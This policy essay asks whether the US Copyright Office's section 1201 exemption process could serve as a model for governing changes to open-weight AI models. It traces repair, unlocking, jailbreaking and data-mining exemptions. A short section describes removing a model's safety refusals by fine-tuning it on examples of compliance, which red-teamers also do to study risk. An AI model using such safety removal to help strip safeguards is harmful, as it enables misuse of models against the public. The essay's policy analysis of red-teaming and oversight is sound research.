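# What copyright's anti-circumvention exemptions teach about governing changes to open-weight AI models

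## What would it mean to govern changes to open-weight models by exemption?

Section 1201 of US copyright law, enacted in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), makes it illegal to break digital locks on copyrighted works. Congress expected that the ban would sometimes stop people from doing lawful things. So every three years the Copyright Office takes petitions from people affected in this way, hears from opponents, and recommends exemptions that last three years. Nine of these rulemakings have finished. The tenth opened in June 2026, and the Office will take comments until March 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

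An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Users can retrain it for a new job, remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, or probe it for faults, and the company that released it can do little to stop them. Lawmakers have not settled which of these activities, if any, the law should restrict. One possible approach, modeled on section 1201, would forbid a category of changes by default, then allow exceptions on evidence and for a limited time. No law now works this way for model weights. Whether one could is a question of institutional design, and the main evidence is a quarter-century of copyright practice.

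### What section 1201 forbids

When a restaurant's ice cream machine breaks, the manufacturer can use a passcode to lock the owner out of the part of its copyrighted software that reports what went wrong. Advocates quoted in *US Copyright Office Says You Can Fix McDonald's Ice Cream Machines* complained that manufacturers such as Taylor, which makes McDonald's machines, used digital locks to keep repair information out of reach. The restaurant owns its machine, and repairing it does not in itself violate copyright. But as the NYU Engelberg Center's *Unbalanced Interests* explains, circumventing a lock is a violation on its own, even when the reason for doing it is legal.

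In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress, who adopts the exemptions, added one for repairing retail-level commercial food preparation equipment. Zambrano Ramos (2024), in *Advancing Innovation in a Software-Enabled World*, welcomed it on behalf of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult. NTIA had wanted a broader exemption covering the full range of commercial and industrial equipment.

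The ban's reach depends on two definitions. The statutory text printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* defines an access control as a technological measure that, in its ordinary operation, requires some information, process or treatment to be applied with the copyright owner's authority before anyone can gain access to the work. Passwords and encryption are the usual examples. Circumvention means descrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority. The U.S. Copyright Office's *A Legal Overview of Section 1201* (2026) explains that this ban does not cover measures that only prevent copying, although copying the work afterwards may well be infringement. Many real locks, such as the one on a DVD, block both access and copying.

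Congress treated breaking a lock and supplying the means to break it as separate offences. The act ban covers the person who circumvents an access control. The tool ban covers anyone who makes, imports, offers to the public or otherwise traffics in a technology, product, service or component for circumvention. It applies if the item is primarily designed for that purpose, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller knowingly markets it for that purpose.

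The triennial rulemaking can lift only the act ban. The U.S. Copyright Office says in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current cycle, that it has no authority to adopt exemptions from the tool ban; only Congress can do that. The restaurant owner may therefore bypass the passcode herself, but the exemption does not cover a firm that sells her a device to do it. Whether she may have a technician do it for her is less clear, since the tool ban extends to services, and Zambrano Ramos lists unclear rules on third-party help among NTIA's complaints about the process.

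Congress did not have to divide things this way. It wrote several permanent exemptions into the statute, and those for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing loosen the ban on circumvention tools as well as the ban on circumvention. A researcher who studies encryption flaws in good faith may build a circumvention tool and pass it to a collaborator. Anyone drafting a similar regime would have to decide whether permission to do something includes permission to share the means of doing it.

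### Weights, and what people do to them

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes them as, in effect, the "procedure" that makes up an AI system's functionality. The leading American laboratories have traditionally kept their weights private. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) explains that they run the models on their own servers and sell access through an interface that receives requests from customers' software. A company that does this can watch for abuse, cut off a customer or quickly replace a faulty version.

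When developers release a model's weights, they publish a file that users can run on whatever hardware they choose, and the developers can't shut the model down or recall the copies. Khawam (2026) states in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to change what it does. A hospital might train a general model on a few thousand of its own discharge summaries so that it writes them in the hospital's format. The training procedure repeatedly compares the model's output with the examples and adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to them. This produces a new file of weights that makes the model behave differently. Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model from scratch, which is much of the appeal of open weights.

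Safety removal is altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Developers usually train a model to refuse in the last stages of its preparation, and others can reverse that training. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* notes that this takes only minutes in some cases. In 2024 Henderson and Lemley wrote that no reliable method existed for preventing harmful modification of openly released weights, though researchers were trying to make it harder and more expensive. The harm that concerned them was already occurring, as people regularly modified open image generators to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. San Francisco's City Attorney had sued the owners of websites built on such models.

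Red-teaming is deliberately testing a system for harmful or unintended behaviour in order to find and report flaws. It can be done without changing the weights, for example by asking a model awkward questions and recording the answers.

In practice these activities overlap. Fine-tuning is a common way to remove safety training. Someone collects examples of a model complying with requests it should refuse, then trains the model on them. A red-teamer may do the same, because the only way to learn what a malicious user would get from a stripped model is to strip one. Two people could run the same procedure on the same weights and end with the same file, one intending to publish a warning and the other to misuse the model. A law that sorted modifications by technique would treat them the same way. Sorting by purpose would require some way to establish the purpose, which the model's output may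 not show. Henderson and Lemley point out that a phishing email can look identical to a harmless one.

### The design

Applying the section 1201 design to open-weight models would start with a statute forbidding some category of changes to released models. Deciding how broad to make that category would be hard. A ban on all fine-tuning would cover almost everyone who adapts an open model for work. Most of them would be unaffected if the statute banned only the removal of safety features, but Congress would then have to define what counts as a safety feature and how much weakening counts as removal.

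People whom the ban kept from doing something worthwhile would then petition for an exception. They would describe a class of models, a class of users and a purpose, as petitioners do now for copyrighted works. Copyright exemptions can be very specific. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists one for film excerpts in nonfiction multimedia e-books. Supporters would file evidence, opponents would answer it, and supporters would reply. An agency would weigh the record and publish a decision with reasons. Each exception would expire after a fixed term, three years for copyright, unless someone came forward to renew it.

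In copyright, the burden of proof lies with the people who want an exemption. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's 2026 notice, users must establish that the ban is harming their ability to use works in ways that do not violate copyright, or is likely to harm it within the next three years. If nobody petitions, or the evidence is thin, the ban stands. This burden of proof may be the most consequential feature that a similar system for open-weight models would inherit. If experts did not know whether a kind of modification was dangerous, it would stay banned, at least until the next round.

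An exemption covers everyone who fits its description, so a restaurant owner can rely on the 2024 rule without ever having asked the government for it. Under case-by-case licensing, a named applicant would need an official's approval for each model or project before starting. Under a general permission, anyone could alter a model for any purpose that no specific law forbids, which is roughly the position today.

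Recent American proposals have leaned towards official approval, though more for releases than for later changes. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to give the government power to block unsafe models, though the text was only a draft. Vagle argues that any licensing regime for weights should carry First Amendment protections, since it is unclear whether weights are speech. An exemption regime would probably raise the same First Amendment problem, because it too would make people wait for permission.

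The division between acts and tools fits models awkwardly. The restaurant owner who bypasses her passcode gets one working ice cream machine, but someone who strips the refusals from a model gets a file that anybody else can use. Publishing that file looks much more like supplying a tool than like opening one's own machine. Under a regime that copied section 1201 exactly, a petitioner could win the right to make a modified model but would have no way to win the right to share it, even with another laboratory that wanted to check the findings.

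### What exists already

Developers use licences and terms of use to try to restrict what people do with released weights. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce these restrictions. A licence depends on the weights being under copyright, and they may be purely functional, in which case copyright does not protect them. Terms of use bind only those who dealt with the company. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, violations of such terms were common, but no developer had sued a user for damages or an injunction over them. They also expected the DMCA to offer developers only limited help, which leaves open how far section 1201 applies to released weights.

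No one appears to have published a proposal to apply the section 1201 procedure to model weights. The nearest work borrows parts of the procedure or resembles it. Henderson and Lemley want statutes, rather than private terms, to separate good uses of AI from bad ones. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) draws directly on the DMCA's history, including the exemption that security researchers had to request, to argue that AI platforms should promise not to sue people who test their systems for research. Such a safe harbour is a standing, conditional promise that nobody has to petition for. It is meant for people who examine models, which leaves out most of those who adapt them.

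The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes the closest structure, though on a different subject. Congress would forbid the government to use certain types of AI for certain protected purposes. A president who wanted an exception would submit a detailed proposal, including the authorised users and permitted modifications, and Congress would vote on it as ordinary legislation. This is a default ban with specific exceptions, but each exception covers a single deployment, which makes it closer to licensing, and the ban restricts the state.

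People who know the copyright process well have been wary of extending it to other issues. In 2024 the Librarian declined to exempt AI safety research, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* concluded that researchers acting in good faith still lacked a clear legal safe harbour. The Librarian described section 1201 in that cycle as "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies", and Zambrano Ramos agreed wholeheartedly on behalf of NTIA. They objected to using a copyright proceeding for questions that are not about copyright. Their objection does not settle how well a similar proceeding would work if Congress designed it for AI models from the start.

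A default ban would meet resistance. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter supporting open weights and asking policymakers for targeted measures rather than sweeping restrictions. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that AI policy proposals too often assume one company controls distribution and can govern what happens downstream, when open development often has no such company. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that closing access, on its own, moves the danger to places that are harder to see and govern. Tech Policy Press has published the opposite argument, that whatever justifies government oversight of safety controls on closed models also justifies it for open ones.

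To judge how much the copyright experience applies to this dispute, we first need to know what a petitioner must prove and what nine rulemakings have granted and refused. We also need to know how the Copyright Office responded when opponents argued that breaking a lock would endanger people, not just reduce sales, and why, in 2024, AI researchers did not get the exemption they had requested.

It is also unclear whether existing law covers changes to released weights. If people could file petitions to modify models, evidence of the benefits and harms of modification would decide most of them. Another question is how a request to fine-tune a model, remove its refusals or red-team it would fare under the tests that the ice cream machine petition passed. A ban on altering a file may mean little once thousands of people have copies, and the three-year exemption cycle is long for AI. If the exemption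 process cannot cope with these problems, would licensing, liability or a safe harbour work better?

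## How does the Copyright Office decide on an exemption?

To request a new exemption, a petitioner files one short form explaining in plain terms what people want to do with a copyrighted work and what stops them. In the notice that opened the current cycle, the U.S. Copyright Office lists the details it finds most helpful: the type of work, the device or service that holds it, the purpose, the kind of user and the barrier. Petitioners don't have to draft legal language, and the Office asks them to save their evidence for later.

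The ninth rulemaking on exemptions took almost seventeen months, from the opening notice in June 2023 to the final rule in October 2024.

### From petition to rule

The Office first groups overlapping petitions into classes, so that people who want similar exemptions can argue for them together. It publishes the classes in a notice of proposed rulemaking, along with the legal and factual questions it wants commenters to address. At this stage, it rejects a petition only if the law could not permit the exemption regardless of the evidence, as it did with three petitions in 2014. The Office can redraw the classes as it learns more.

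Commenters then build the record in three rounds. In the first, supporters must present their complete case, both law and evidence, and people who take no side may contribute information. Opponents respond in the second. In the third, supporters and neutral commenters may reply but cannot raise new issues or evidence, so supporters cannot fill gaps that opponents have found in their evidence. The U.S. Copyright Office limits long comments to twenty-five pages per class, excluding exhibits, and comments that only register support or opposition to 5,000 characters.

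The Office then holds virtual hearings on questions that the written comments left unclear. Participants may give demonstrations but should not bring new arguments. Afterwards, the Office may send written questions to particular participants, including about the wording of an exemption. It allows private contact about the proceeding only after the hearings and under published rules.

The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, then consults NTIA. The statute requires her to report and comment on NTIA's views in her recommendation, but she need not follow them. In 2024, for example, NTIA did not get the broader repair exemption it wanted. The Register's recommendation includes draft regulatory text. The Librarian considers the recommendation and adopts a final rule, whose exemptions expire after three years.

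The two most recent cycles followed nearly the same calendar. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) records that the ninth cycle drew about 50 submissions in its comment rounds, which is a small number for nationwide rules.

| Step | Ninth cycle | Tenth cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | 8 June 2023 | 9 June 2026 |
| Petitions and renewal comments due | 7 July to 25 August 2023 | 24 August to 28 September 2026 |
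| Notice of proposed rulemaking | 19 October 2023 | 28 October 2026 |
| Supporters' evidence due | 22 December 2023 | 7 December 2026 |
| Opponents' evidence due | 20 February 2024 | 22 February 2027 |
| Replies due | 19 March 2024 | 22 March 2027 |
| Hearings | 16–18 April 2024 | after the replies |
| Register's recommendation | 18 October 2024 | before the final rule |
| Final rule | 28 October 2024 | expected October 2027 |

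In the tenth cycle, the U.S. Copyright Office received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions. According to its page for the proceeding, the Register intends to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for medical device repair. The Office grouped that contested renewal and the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. In *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investment newsletter article that quotes the October notice at length, Gayed (2026) counts 25 requests for new or expanded exemptions. One of them would let owners of smart televisions remove the software that recognises what they are watching.

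### What a petitioner must prove

Under the statute, an exemption requires present or likely harm to noninfringing uses (those that do not violate copyright). This test has several parts, and a petition can fail on any of them.

The petition has to concern a class of copyrighted works, since section 1201 protects only copyrighted works. A class can start from a broad category such as "motion pictures" or "computer programs", but an exemption for all computer programs would permit far more than anyone had shown a need for. The Office can narrow a class by use or by user, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) explains.

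Under the exemptions, the same act can be lawful for one person and unlawful for another, depending on who they are and why they do it. The current list, which the U.S. Copyright Office published for people seeking renewals, has many examples. Anyone may break the lock on a 3D printer, but only to use alternative printing material. The exemption for vehicle operating data covers owners, lessees and people acting on their behalf. Scholars affiliated with a nonprofit institution of higher education may break access controls on electronic books for text and data mining, meaning large-scale analysis by computer, if they do it for research or teaching. Students and staff may do it at their direction, but a company doing the same analysis would not qualify. The Office confirmed in October 2026, in a passage that Gayed quotes, that this exemption allows researchers to compile training data for AI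 models.

The use itself must be likely not to infringe copyright. Petitioners often rely on fair use, the doctrine that permits some unauthorised copying for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user takes, and the effect on the market for the work. Courts usually haven't ruled on the exact use in a petition, so the Register has to judge how a court would weigh these factors.

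The ban must also be what is stopping people from doing what they want. An exemption would not help if they could already do it without breaking a lock, or if some other obstacle would stop them anyway. Opponents can often dispute this point, and AI researchers had trouble with it in their 2024 petition.

In weighing the evidence of harm, the Librarian must examine five statutory factors:

- how available copyrighted works are for use;
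- how available they are for nonprofit archiving, preservation and education;
- how the ban affects criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research;
- how circumvention affects the market for the works or their value;
- any other factor the Librarian considers appropriate.

The first four factors are about the use and value of copyrighted works. Other concerns, such as physical danger to the public, fit most naturally under the last factor, where Congress gave no guidance on how much they should count.

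The petitioner has to prove all this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely than not. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, restated the standard in September 2026 in an opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026). The court also stressed that the inquiry concerns the future. The Librarian considers a whole class of works over the coming three years, so petitioners do not need to wait until the ban has hurt them. They do need evidence good enough to support a prediction, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the ban stays in place.

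### Renewal

Exemptions lapse every three years, and having to prove the whole case again each time would be a heavy burden on users. In a 2017 study, the Copyright Office concluded that it could rely on evidence from an earlier proceeding if it was still reliable. The Office has offered streamlined renewal since the 2018 cycle.

A renewal petitioner explains in a paragraph or two why people still need the exemption. She also signs a declaration that, to the best of her knowledge, nothing material has changed in the facts or the law behind the original decision. Anyone with relevant personal knowledge can petition, including people who took no part in earlier rounds. The petitioner must request the exemption exactly as it stands. Anyone who wants it to cover another activity must file a separate petition and prove the case for that activity from the beginning.

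The Copyright Office's decision can be very easy. Weinberg, who directs the NYU Engelberg Center, asked the Office on 21 August to renew the 3D printer exemption. Nobody opposed the request, and on 28 October the Office announced that it intended to renew the exemption (Weinberg, *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked*, 2026).

Opponents can stop a streamlined renewal only with what the Office calls meaningful opposition, which is evidence that the old record is no longer a sound basis for the exemption. This could be a new court decision, a new technology, or a business model that changes the market for the works. Speculation does not count. In 2020 one objector argued that the petitioners had not shown that the record was unchanged. The Office dismissed the objection because the objector had offered no evidence of a change. The Office also refuses to consider complaints that some users might be going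 beyond an exemption's terms, because renewal depends on whether the earlier evidence still holds.

Once the Librarian has granted an exemption, the burden in practice shifts to the people who want to end it. They have to find something new, while supporters can rely on a record that may be six or nine years old. The Office has shown some unease about this. In 2023 it noted that petitioners had filed nearly identical requests in two successive cycles, testifying each time that a professor was still working on her series of e-books. It suggested that next time they describe her progress or find someone else who had used the exemption. In its 2026 notice, the Office also invited current evidence for other long-standing exemptions but didn't require it.

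If a renewal meets meaningful opposition, the Office treats it as a new petition, and supporters must build a fresh record through the three rounds of comment.

### Medical device repair

Hospitals often use independent service organisations, which repair scanners and other equipment but don't belong to the manufacturer. The equipment runs on copyrighted software, and access controls can keep these firms out of it. In the eighth rulemaking, which opened in June 2020, two such firms, Summit Imaging and Transtate Equipment, petitioned for an exemption. They also wanted access to manuals and other servicing materials stored on the devices, according to the trade magazine TechNation. Opponents replied that authorised repair services were adequate, in effect arguing that the ban was causing no harm.

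The Register sided with the petitioners on 19 October 2021, and the Librarian adopted the exemption nine days later. It covers the software that runs a lawfully acquired medical device or system, along with associated data files, when breaking the lock is necessary to diagnose, maintain or repair the equipment. The exemption is limited to those purposes, but any repairer can use it, whether a hospital's own technician or an outside firm.

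Two trade associations for manufacturers, the Advanced Medical Technology Association (AdvaMed) and the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance, sued in February 2022 under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act lets people ask a court to set aside arbitrary or unlawful decisions by federal agencies. A district court dismissed the case in March 2023 without deciding whether the exemption was sound. It reasoned that the Library of Congress is part of "the Congress" and so is not an agency, as Stanford Fair Use's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2024) explains.

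On 7 June 2024 the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision 2–1 in an opinion by Judge Neomi Rao (Free State Foundation, *D.C. Circuit Affirms APA Reviewability of Copyright Exemptions Rules*, 2024). The court held that rules under section 1201 can be challenged like other copyright rules. AdvaMed welcomed the ruling as a gain for patient safety and spoke of "unauthorized and unregulated repair companies" hacking into life-saving devices. The government did not seek further review, according to *The Future of Copyright Rulemaking* by Reid, a law professor who thinks courts should be able to review the rulemaking.

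When the exemption came up for renewal in the ninth cycle, the manufacturers had a new legal argument. In 2023 the Supreme Court had held in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* that when a commercial use has the same purpose as the original work, or nearly the same, the first fair-use factor will probably weigh against fair use. The manufacturers argued that repairers used the software for its original purpose. The Register was not persuaded. In her view, the software's original purpose was to operate a working device, and repair supported that purpose without displacing it. The Librarian renewed the exemption in October 2024.

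The district court ruled for the Library on the merits in July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Anti-Hacking Exemption for Medical Device Repair Upheld Again* (2025) reports that Judge Beryl Howell found the Library's explanations "thorough and well-reasoned". The manufacturers appealed again, and on 1 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exemption.

### How the court reasoned

To win a challenge of this kind, the manufacturers had to show that the Librarian had broken the law, ignored something important or reached a conclusion that the evidence could not support. The court applied that standard as it went through the four fair-use factors, rather than deciding for itself whether repair is fair use.

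To assess the purpose and character of a use, a court asks whether it merely replaces the original work or serves a further purpose, which would make it "transformative". The manufacturers argued that the software at issue was made for repair, so repairers were using it as intended. The court answered that the software described in the rulemaking record was the software that operates a device in the clinic, and that using it to get a broken machine working again was a different purpose. The manufacturers' own comments in the ninth rulemaking supported this reading. One association had described the software's purpose as "operating a medical device or system", and the other had said that it enabled devices to function.

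The manufacturers also objected that repair firms make money. A commercial use can still be fair, and the judges thought customers were paying for labour and expertise. The manufacturers compared the firms to someone who sells tickets to an illegally downloaded film. The court rejected the comparison because the person showing the film is selling the copied work, while the repairer is paid to restore a machine.

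The nature of the work was the easiest of the four fair use factors to assess. Copyright protects creative works more strongly than functional ones, and both sides accepted that the software was functional, so the Librarian had reasonably counted this factor in favour of fair use.

The manufacturers objected that repairers may copy an entire program. The court replied that copying a whole work can be justified when a valid purpose requires it. The exemption allowed only the temporary access needed for repair, and the manufacturers did not develop an argument that repairers could manage with less. The Register had also given little weight to the amount copied.

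The remaining issue was harm to the market. The manufacturers pointed to revenue they would lose when hospitals chose cheaper repairers, but fair use considers harm to the market for the copyrighted work and works derived from it. The Register had found that manufacturers sell the software with the equipment and that it has no separate value. One of the associations had also told the Office that medical imaging software had no independent market apart from the devices. Repairers could not keep additional copies for use on other machines, and they were not selling software of their own. Revenue lost to competing repairers was therefore not the kind of market harm that fair use considers.

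Most of this reasoning depends on the factual finding that the software in question operates the device. On appeal, the manufacturers tried to argue that separate repair software existed, with its own licences and market. If so, a repairer who used it would be using it for its original purpose, perhaps without paying for something that manufacturers sell. But the court found that the manufacturers had mentioned this distinction to the Office only vaguely and without evidence, and it upheld the exemption on the existing record.

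### The exemption goes back to the start

The deadline for objecting to renewals in the tenth cycle fell four weeks later, on 28 September 2026. This time AdvaMed submitted sworn declarations from device company executives. It argued that servicing software and maintenance documents are different works from the software that runs a device, that different locks protect them, and that manufacturers license and sell them separately. According to Gayed, whose account quotes the Office's notice, Philips North America and a group representing the film, music and video game industries also objected.

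Eight petitions asked for renewal. One came from TriMedx, a repair company whose customers range from small rural hospitals to large city health systems. The showing required for renewal is minimal, but the Office still set one petition aside because it contained only two brief sentences.

On 28 October the Office took the exemption out of streamlined renewal. It found, in a phrase Gayed quotes, that the opponents' evidence "may cast uncertainty" on whether the old record was still reliable. That is a much weaker finding than a decision that repair infringes copyright. The Register could still recommend the exemption, or keep it for operating software and drop it for separately licensed servicing tools. Supporters have lost the right to rely on the evidence from 2021 and have until 7 December to present a complete case.

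The existing exemption stays in force until October 2027, when it will expire unless the Librarian adopts it again, as DOTmed, a trade site for medical equipment, told repair firms in June. Hospitals therefore have about a year's warning that their legal position may change.

The manufacturers succeeded by filing evidence that they could apparently have filed years earlier. They know how they write and license their software, and the Office depends on the parties for such information. The court could consider only whether the Librarian had dealt reasonably with what the parties supplied. In such a proceeding, a side that holds the relevant facts privately can lose one round, study why it lost and return with better documents. Repair firms can do the same, but they know less about the software than the manufacturers do.

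### Who makes the decision

The manufacturers were suing Carla Hayden as Librarian when they won their first appeal, but by the second appeal the defendant was Todd Blanche, as acting Librarian. Reid has noted the continuing struggle over who leads the Library and the Copyright Office. Its outcome could matter for exemptions because the Register does the analysis but the Librarian has the legal power to adopt the rule.

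Congress is considering a change to this arrangement. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act, by voice vote. The bill would end the Library's supervision of the Office and transfer several powers directly to the Register, whom the president would appoint and the Senate would confirm (Mullin, 2026). Its backers present it as a technical reorganisation. Mullin opposes the bill in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and expects it to make the Office more political and weaken the few checks that protect the public interest.

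The bill would also have to pass the Senate. The existing arrangement remained in force in November 2026, when the Office's page on the tenth cycle still described the Librarian as the official who adopts exemptions. If the powers the bill transfers include adopting exemptions, one presidential appointee would both recommend an exemption and grant it. NTIA also answers to the president. Petitioners in the current cycle could then have their cases decided in October 2027 by a different official from the one they filed with.

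## What have nine rulemakings granted and refused?

The Librarian adopted two exemptions in 2000. The Register counted more than two dozen for 2024 in her recommendation for that cycle, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). The list has grown mostly because existing exemptions are renewed while each cycle adds a few more.

| Cycle | Proposed | Granted | A notable grant | A notable refusal |
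|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 235 opening comments | 2 | Lists of websites blocked by filtering software | Films on DVD |
| 2003 | 51 opening comments | 4 | Ebooks whose locks disable reading aloud | Playing DVDs on Linux computers |
| 2006 | 74 opening comments | 6 | Film clips for media studies classes | Programs that need obsolete operating systems |
| 2010 | — | 6 | Jailbreaking phones | Music and video whose licence servers might close |
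| 2012 | — | 5 | Research on captions and audio description | Jailbreaking game consoles |
| 2015 | 27 classes | 10 | Jailbreaking tablets and smart televisions | Personal copies of films and ebooks |
| 2018 | 12 classes | 14 | Jailbreaking voice assistants | Personal copies of films |
| 2021 | 17 classes | 21 | Text and data mining | Recording livestreamed sport |
| 2024 | 7 classes | 22 | Shared use of text and data mining collections | Off-site access to preserved video games |

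For the first three cycles, the "proposed" figures are the number of opening comments. From 2015, they are the number of classes into which the Office sorted new petitions. The "granted" figures are the number of numbered classes in each final rule. They include renewals, which is why the Librarian granted more classes in 2018 than the Office had put out for comment.

The totals depend on how requests are counted, so they don't give a reliable success rate. In 2024 the Register wrote that she recommended granting all or part of four of the seven new classes, but her list names only three. She may have counted the film and text halves of one class separately, or included the software preservation class, where she refused the request but clarified an existing limit. The NYU Engelberg Center counts nine new requests in the same cycle because two of the classes had two parts. In 2003 the Librarian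 granted four classes and refused at least 22 groups of proposals, but some of those groups contained little more than a complaint about the law.

### Writing the user into the exemption

The first list of exemptions was short partly because the ban had not yet taken effect. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2000), witnesses who said they needed to break locks could not name a case in which they had, though doing so was still legal.

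The two petitions that succeeded came with evidence nobody contradicted. Critics of web-filtering software had already decrypted its lists of blocked sites, and one of them alleged an error rate of 76%. Other people could no longer open software they had paid for because its dongle, a hardware lock attached to the computer, had failed after the vendor went out of business or stopped helping. The Librarian let the filtering exemption lapse in 2006, when its supporters relied only on their old evidence.

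Many other early requests failed because of how they defined the "class of works" to be exempted. The Register held that a class had to be defined by the works themselves, and that she could not limit it to certain people or purposes. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2003) describes a petitioner who wanted to break locks on music and films where a legitimate research project required it. The Register would not consider the request because it defined the class mainly by the purpose of the research.

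This rule made narrow requests risky to grant. An exemption for a professor who needed to copy film clips for a lecture would also have let anyone else unlock the same films for any lawful use.

A request from film professors changed how exemptions were defined in 2006. The professors wanted to compile short excerpts from DVDs, which were encrypted with a system called CSS, because DVDs kept the original colours and proportions of older films better than the alternatives did. The studios and other copyright owners objected that an exemption would reach far beyond the professors. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2006), the Register agreed that this concern was well founded and addressed it by including the user and the use in the definition of the exempt class. The exemption covered works in a college film department's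 library, and only when media studies or film professors copied portions for the classroom. She acknowledged that she might otherwise have had to choose between an exemption that was too broad and none at all.

She applied the same method to old software in that cycle. Owners of old video games accepted that the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, only wanted to preserve the games, but they worried about who else might use its exemption. The renewed exemption covered only preservation by libraries and archives.

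Nearly all the later growth depends on this change, which made exemptions narrower and easier to grant. It took three cycles to happen, but a statute on modified models could include it from the start.

### Phone unlocking

Mobile carriers often sold phones with software that tied them to one network. Unlocking means changing that software so the phone works on another network. The Librarian first exempted unlocking in 2006. Both of NTIA's letters to the Register in that rulemaking cycle were about this proposal. The Register reasoned that carriers used the locks to keep subscribers, a business purpose unrelated to protecting the value of the phone's software.

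The Librarian renewed the exemption for used phones in 2010 but narrowed it two years later. The Register found that customers could by then buy unlocked phones, and that many carriers would unlock a phone on request. She also thought that recent court decisions had made it less certain that customers owned the copies of the software on their phones. NTIA disagreed, arguing that people should not have to buy another phone to change carriers, but the Librarian followed the Register. *Just In* (Price, 2012) reported that the new rule would take effect on 28 October 2012. The rule covered only phones that people already had or acquired within the following 90 days. People would need the carrier's permission to unlock any phone bought after 26 January 2013.

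More than 114,000 people signed a petition to the White House, which endorsed unlocking in March 2013. Congress then passed the Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act, which President Obama signed on 1 August 2014. The Act restored the 2010 exemption and allowed owners to have someone else do the unlocking, but it did not make the exemption permanent. Congress returned the subject to the triennial process and told the Librarian to consider tablets and other wireless devices in the next rulemaking. The Librarian added several of these in 2015, and the current exemption covers wireless devices in general.

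The 2012 decision applied the usual test, which requires that the ban itself be what stops people. Applied to models, the same reasoning could end a permission to alter open weights once a developer offered researchers an approved alternative, even if the researchers thought it worse. Congress restored the phone owners' exemption because there were many of them and the issue was easy to explain, but few other petitioners could expect the same help.

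### Jailbreaking

Jailbreaking means altering a device to run programs its manufacturer has not approved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) asked for an exemption for smartphones in the 2010 cycle, and Apple opposed it. The Register concluded that jailbreaking was probably fair use. Owners altered fewer than 50 bytes of a program of more than 8 million, on phones they had bought, and Apple's objections concerned control of the iPhone more than sales of its software.

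The exemption gradually expanded to more kinds of devices. In 2012 the Register refused to extend it to tablets because supporters had not defined the category well enough to distinguish tablets from laptops and ebook readers. In 2015 they presented better evidence and won coverage for tablets, as well as for smart televisions. The Librarian added voice assistants in 2018 and routers in 2021.

Game consoles have no jailbreaking exemption today, except for libraries, archives and museums that need to jailbreak them to preserve games. In notes from a congressional hearing, Tushnet (2014) records a defender of the law explaining that consoles were excluded because the steps needed to hack one for lawful purposes were the same steps people overwhelmingly used for piracy.

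Phone and console owners both wanted to run software of their choice on machines they owned, but the console petition failed because of what other people would do with the same technique. A petitioner who wanted to remove an open-weight model's refusals would face a similar objection. The phone petitioners did not have to show that nobody would misuse jailbreaking, so the amount of misuse evidently matters.

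A jailbreaking exemption is also less useful than it appears, since most owners cannot write the necessary software and the tool ban still stops others from supplying it. The NYU Engelberg Center suggests the tool ban probably burdens the public more than the ban on circumvention, because it leaves out people without technical skills.

### Text and data mining

In 2021 the Librarian first allowed researchers at nonprofit universities to break the locks on ebooks and films to analyze them by computer. A scholar tracing how novelists' vocabulary changed over fifty years, for example, needs thousands of machine-readable books, and recent books are often available in that form only as locked ebooks.

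The conditions were strict. The institution had to own the copies it used. Researchers could look at the text or film itself only to verify their findings. The institution also had to secure the collection, either with measures agreed with copyright owners or with the measures it used for its own highly confidential information. If it chose its own measures, a copyright owner whose work was in the collection could make a reasonable request for information about them.

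That last condition caused a dispute. Rights holders sent researchers letters asking about their security, and the two sides argued over these inquiries in the 2024 rulemaking. An exemption does not normally require anyone to report to the government, so the letters were one of the few ways rights holders could check compliance. But for a researcher with no legal department, a letter from a major rights holder is a reason to avoid the exemption altogether.

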